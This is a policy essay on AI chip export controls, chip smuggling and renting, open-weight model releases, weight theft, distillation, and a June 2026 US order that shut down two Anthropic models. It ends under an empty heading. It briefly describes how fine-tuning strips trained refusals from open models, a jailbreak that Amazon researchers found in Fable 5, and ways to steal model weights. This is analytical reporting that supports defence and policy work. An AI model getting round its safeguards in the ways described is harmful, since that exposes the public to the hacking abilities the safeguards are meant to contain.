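### The AI chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it passed two tests. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

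TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its data transfer rate was also exactly at the threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Both could be legally exported to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which surprised American developers at the end of 2024.

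BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data test and limiting how much processing power a chip could pack into a given area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower band of restrictions began. The H100 scored about 15,800. But the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips, and most other countries would have had a quota. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. Industry and some allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would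 not enforce the rule.

The administration then reversed itself on China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power, nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's default had been to refuse such applications, but in January 2026 it began considering them case by case. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States faced a 25% tariff.

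By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

Very few of these chips had arrived by the summer, mainly because of Beijing. The newsletter AI Central explains that the American licences required the chips to stay in China, while the Chinese government told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that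 China let in limited numbers from August. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping in November without publicly explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price, so most were probably unsold or the count is wrong.

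### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them over the internet. For years this was probably legal, since BIS had advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. The House twice passed versions of a Remote Access Security Act to change the law, the first of which stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The administration acted first, with a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for possible smuggling. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main parts. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to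 a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. The rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At the rate used above, 750 chips would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The limit therefore rules out a frontier run but allows smaller models to be trained. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face future export restrictions. The limit applies to the combined total across linked sites, but enforcing it depends on data centre operators knowing who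 ultimately owns their customers.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the remote access bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. China also has ways to retaliate. It makes 99% of the world's newly produced low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 after an earlier round of chip limits. China called the new rule a violation of the two countries' trade truce but extended its suspension of the gallium ban, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

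### How many chips got through

All figures for AI chip smuggling are estimates, because smugglers don't report their sales. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied that they had about 100,000 H100s in stock, but nobody could verify those claims.

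*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers a longer period. Indictments and press investigations alone pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, the report's median estimate was 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of China's total computing power are themselves accurate only to an order of magnitude, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

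Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs statistics often disagree for other reasons. Some buyers acquire restricted chips openly. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found a contract for four restricted A100s at a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China. He had previously denied that chips were being diverted.

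Renting chips may now give China more computing power than smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, and that renting American chips could have added more than 60% to China's computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, expected that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and 7% from smuggling.

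### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China's factories can't yet make enough AI chips to replace those blocked by export limits. Without ASML's best machines, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to make advanced chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more of them. Memory is also scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, makes 800,000 in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. David Feith, a former US official, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for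 the United States. Both sources support keeping the controls, but their estimates of Huawei's share would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for China to be close to catching up.

Chinese developers have said that the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less computing power for training. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot, another leading developer, stopped accepting new subscribers when its servers neared capacity.

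Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of about seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap is wider on some dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests that British and American government testers ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable American models did so for about 20. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the versions customers use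 would have done less.

A shortage of chips explains only part of this gap. Chinese firms also have less capital, though they can narrow the gap by training on the outputs of American models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Congress that limited computing power and money had pushed Chinese companies to make their models more efficient.

### How a compute limit erodes

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor k each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will, after t years, need

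10²⁶ / kᵗ

After three years, the divisor is 3³ = 27 if k = 3 and 6³ = 216 if k = 6. The table also gives the number of H100-class chips needed to finish the run in 100 days if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, k = 3 | Chips | FLOP needed, k = 6 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 28,900 | 10²⁶ | 28,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
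| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 134 |

At k = 6, a Chinese company could do the job with the 750 chips it may rent under the November rule after a little over two years. At k = 3, it would have to wait a little over three years. These figures assume that chips don't improve, so the number of chips needed would actually fall faster.

Nobody knows k precisely. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which gives a k of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the low end would reduce the requirement only to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high end to about 7 × 10²³, a 25-fold difference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that k was about 4. The estimates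 cover text prediction, and k could be quite different for skills such as hacking. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the past improvement appeared only in very large models. If so, k is lower for someone with a few hundred chips, and limits on small clusters would last longer than the table suggests.

The erosion of export limits matters less if a government only wants to stay ahead of other countries. Any given capability takes less compute over time, but American developers keep using more compute to reach new ones. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country with little of that supply can fall further behind the leading developers even as it gains every capability they had three years earlier. To keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere, a government would have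 to lower its limit every year, which COCOM's successors never managed to do with supercomputers.

### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters say the controls preserved an American lead. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the right strategy, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that limits on chipmaking equipment were crucial, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The Chinese production figures and Liang's complaint support this view. The equipment limits have probably mattered most, because a bus-sized machine that needs its maker's engineers to keep it running is much harder to smuggle than a box of chips.

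Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that a ban pushes China to build its own industry, and that selling it chips would keep it dependent on American technology. He has a financial interest, but others see the same effect. American Affairs describes a Chinese effort, driven increasingly by the AI competition, to replace American AI hardware and the tools for making it. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, expect the halt in Nvidia's shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, but they also expect the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last.

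What happened in 2026 counts against the second half of Huang's argument. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own suppliers. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules. The controls very likely made that effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, but selling more American chips would probably not have made China content to depend on them.

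The third complaint is that the government never properly enforced the rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays New York Times reporting that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty building at its listed address. If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers supplied about half as much computing power as China got from legal imports and its own factories combined. That is too much smuggling for a policy meant to deny China chips, but China still had far less computing power than American companies. The controls most likely set China back years in chipmaking and some months in AI models, and better enforcement would likely have set it back further.

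### No limit on American training

These rules restrict who gets chips but don't limit what an American company may train in the United States. The closest thing to such a limit was President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025. One condition of the H200 rule even protects domestic development by barring exports to China that would reduce the supply of chips to American customers.

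The politicians who want tighter controls mostly want to win the AI race. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she also wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but the hearing was about keeping American chips from China.

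The US government could use the same choke point more easily at home, because Nvidia and the largest data centres are within its jurisdiction. It would probably need a new law, and it would face the objection that a rival would go ahead anyway, which Truman's advisers failed to overcome in 1950. Scher and colleagues, who favour a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

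## Open-weight models and stolen copies

Limits on chips work best before a model is trained, while its developer still needs tens of thousands of chips. Once trained, the model is a file of weights, and a government that wants to control it has to control copying, which is harder than controlling any other stage of AI development.

### Moving and running the file

Some large models now have a trillion weights or more. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed for a data centre, sending that takes

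10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so it would take about 37 minutes at the same precision. A 100-megabit home connection would need 22 hours for the one-terabyte file.

A plutonium thief has to get the material past guards and radiation detectors, and the plant's records then show a shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who applied the same accounting formula to weights would find nothing missing, however many copies had been stolen. Eight kilograms of plutonium also makes only about one bomb, and the danger ends when police recover it, but if they recover a stolen model they can't know whether the thief has another copy.

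Running the model still takes hardware. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. In practice it takes about 16, because the chips usually come in servers of eight and also need memory for the text they are processing. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 costs $48 an hour. Storing each weight in half a byte, which usually does little harm to quality, cuts the minimum to seven chips. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 28,900 H100s, so a government that restricts access to chips will find it much harder to stop people from running an existing model than to stop a rival from training a new one.

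### Models that developers give away

Developers themselves publish most of the weights that leave their control. Chinese companies are the main source. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. Z.ai, another Beijing company, later published GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists the release date as 4 September and the download count as about 410,000 within a month. There are fewer separate copies than downloads, since one user may download a model many times, but still far too many for anyone to track.

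Western companies publish weights too. In early December 2026, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model and Nvidia was planning to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released a model with 375 billion weights in September, according to the Artifacts Hub, so Washington and Beijing together could not stop every release.

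Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers start with Chinese models partly because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. Price also matters, because any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In the week to 3 December, Chinese developers' models produced 73% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, and American models produced 19%. The count includes closed models, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price. American models still had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter.

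A developer can take down a model's weights after releasing them, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that this would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a kind of download in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files were already spreading between private computers and nobody could recall them. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had let this happen. The leak caused little obvious harm, mainly because LLaMA was weak by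 today's standards.

Meta had given the files to many outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers is harder to steal from, but a determined state could probably still do it. A May 2024 report by the think tank RAND listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It also defined five levels of security, the highest meant to defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought this level was not yet achievable and would take years of work, probably with help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

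Insiders may be the bigger problem. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and software for the benefit of Chinese firms. He copied hundreds of files over about a year before Google noticed. The files did not include a model's weights, but the case suggests how long an employee with ordinary access can go undetected.

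Because the file is so large, defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If they cap outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights at 10 megabits a second, the one-terabyte copy takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, and someone may notice before it finishes. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced a limit of this kind. Such limits don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive.

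Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state has already stolen a frontier model. A careful thief would run the copy in secret, and the victim would still have the original.

### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights, using a method called distillation. The competitor sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

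In March 2023, a Stanford group trained the smallest LLaMA model to imitate an OpenAI model. The group used OpenAI's model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the group's five students preferred the result, Alpaca, about as often as they preferred OpenAI's model. Berkeley researchers soon found that such imitations copy a model's style much better than its knowledge, so people who judge short answers tend to overrate them.

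Better-funded imitators can copy more than a model's style. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that China was stealing American labs' work on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. By mid-November the United States had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

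Distillation is a weaker threat than theft. The imitator still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and usually ends up somewhat behind the original. A developer can also watch for suspicious accounts, or keep its best model off the market. But imitators can pose as customers to use any model that is sold to millions of people.

### Months behind, and further behind at hacking

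*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds 2026), a report by the company that runs the main library of open models, gives the newest estimate of the gap between open and closed models. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, it puts open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, at about a tenth of the cost. Hugging Face has an interest in making open models look good, but Epoch AI, which has no such stake, estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. The gap is probably wider if closed models that are finished but unreleased are included.

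Open models seem to be further behind at hacking, though the evidence is test scores, which are hard to convert into a lag in months. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the government tests of July 2026, but it scored 32% on the browser flaws, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on this one benchmark, and describe the gap as real but narrowing.

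Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulation one time. If that simulation was about as hard, an open model could by then do what no public model could do four months earlier.

A delay of a few months is worth having because software makers can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model that finds the same ones. But attackers will eventually get that model, and the government has to hope that everyone has installed the repairs by then.

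### Why refusals don't hold

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for misuse, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for anything the model should have refused. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent was doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could see the activity and close the accounts.

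Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out the classifiers, and the developer doesn't see what they do with it. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it, and a modest amount of training on different examples weakens the refusals its developer trained into it while leaving most of its abilities intact. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Leicht notes that American officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its classifiers, a safeguard that he says "will never work for open-source models".

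Leaving dangerous material out of the training text works better, because the model then doesn't learn abilities that a later user could uncover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology material from the training text of small models. The gap in the models' knowledge persisted through further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

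Chinese companies have begun to reduce the hacking ability of the models they release. Tencent did so with Hy4 before launching it in early November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect". This approach may also be harder for hacking than for biology, because the companies say their models have become better at finding flaws for defenders to fix, and finding a flaw is a large part of exploiting it.

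### Chips and hosts as a second line of control

Governments keep some influence after a model's release because running a strong model for millions of people takes many chips. Chip limits can therefore hold back a rival that wants to use AI throughout its economy or army, but they do much less against a small group. The National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt at its simulated attack at about £65. The November 2026 chip rule still lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s, enough to run about 46 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each.

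Governments can also put pressure on hosts, the companies that store the files or run open models for customers. Many businesses pay a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to run an open model instead of downloading it. Ordering those companies to stop would end much of the legal use within days. Leicht expects Washington to pressure cloud companies quietly and tighten its purchasing rules. Such pressure would hardly affect a criminal or a foreign intelligence service that already had the file, just as removing encryption software from American websites would not have erased the copies in Norway. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, and that export controls can then work only at the right choke points.

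So far, American officials have mainly considered embarrassing companies that use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose on their websites which ones they use. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, though it says most of its AI is American. Two Republican committee chairs want to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Neither proposal would affect the weights already in circulation.

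### Forbidding release beforehand

The best counterargument is that a government can act before a model's weights get out. A developer has an address, staff and a bank account, and the country where it is based can forbid it to publish the weights.

The United States came closest to controlling weights with the short-lived diffusion rule of January 2025, which created an export category for them, ECCN 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, on the reasonable view that restricting them would achieve nothing. A strong enough open release anywhere in the world would therefore have loosened the control.

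Since dropping the rule in May 2025, Washington has encouraged American companies to publish model weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House told developers in August 2026 that its voluntary pre-release safety tests, which cover the most capable closed models, would not apply to open ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might test open models later if their abilities jumped. The exemption is backwards in one respect, because nobody can recall an open model after release, whereas a company can still switch off a closed one. The argument for it is that open models trail closed ones, so officials will usually have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model first.

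The White House wants cheap American alternatives to both Chinese models and those of the big closed developers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which help sell his company's chips. People familiar with the matter said President Trump and Vice-President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight AI. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign Huang's letter on open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that capable open models could help people make biological weapons. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk is losing innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of model. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories commit to regular open releases,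 after independent risk tests, in return for protection from antitrust law.

China's Ministry of Commerce has gone further, meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (July 2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Many took this as a promise to keep publishing open-weight models, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

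On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passed any one of three tests:

- training took 10²⁶ operations or more
- the model has at least two trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

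No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had reached about a fifth of it. Four models had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The draft would also ban the export of AI for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026), so the draft mainly concerns the model files themselves.

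The draft is permissive towards open releases. It exempts anything already public, and the government promises automatic licences for open-source AI, which Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes as "immediate approval upon filing". ChinaTalk thinks this gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final. Consultation ended in mid-November, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) advises clients that companies already have to register before licensing weights abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open release.

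Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as Beijing showing that it can stop open releases when it wants to. That seems right. Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, but the draft may not be why. The company had also kept an earlier top model closed, apparently for commercial reasons.

A state can therefore stop a company on its territory from publishing a model, if it acts before the upload. Neither government has tried to stop the training. The Chinese draft would let Moonshot build a model of any size and use it in China. A Chinese ban would also not bind Amazon or Abu Dhabi. Each government also has a commercial reason to let the other stop first, because the country that keeps publishing will win the users the other gives up.

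## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which keeps its model weights on its own servers, to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

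Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that block most requests related to hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

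### From a phone call to a shutdown

That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the finding, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that night and the next morning.

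An Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company didn't do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to export the models to any destination or provide them to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the text. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not tell Anthropic to switch either model off, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both.

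The ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Checking the nationality of people who log in would not have been enough, because many businesses build Claude into their own products and send it requests automatically. In those cases, Anthropic may never learn who typed the question.

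Officials got what they had asked for at one o'clock. They had no obvious legal power to make an American company withdraw a product from American customers, but they did have a claim to control foreign customers' access, and Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. The same letter may not work against a company that has already checked its users' nationality, because that company could comply and keep serving Americans.

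### Export law and a letter to one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use technology. Normally the department's export bureau, BIS, publishes a list of controlled items, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which says that the company needs a licence for a particular product and takes effect without public notice or comment. BIS had used such a letter to stop Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025.

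The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule is meant to stop foreign nationals from learning in the United States what their governments couldn't buy. Letting a Canadian in Chicago ask Fable 5 a question therefore counted as an export to Canada. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export regulations don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so if the letter used the term in its usual sense, employees with green cards were exempt.

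Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

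The firm sees several problems with this. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned 2025 diffusion rule covered only model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify the item Fable 5 was needed for. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving any technology or source code, was not an export. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide, including to allies.

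Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a possible First Amendment problem, since courts had treated computer code as speech in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. Such suits are difficult because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies. They also take longer than this order lasted, and once the government had withdrawn it, a court had little reason to decide whether it had been lawful. The government can therefore issue a similar order without having shown in court that this one was lawful.

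The public knows which laws the letter cited but not the facts behind it. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. If officials had evidence that a foreign intelligence service was about to get the models, they haven't released it.

### Two accounts of the cause

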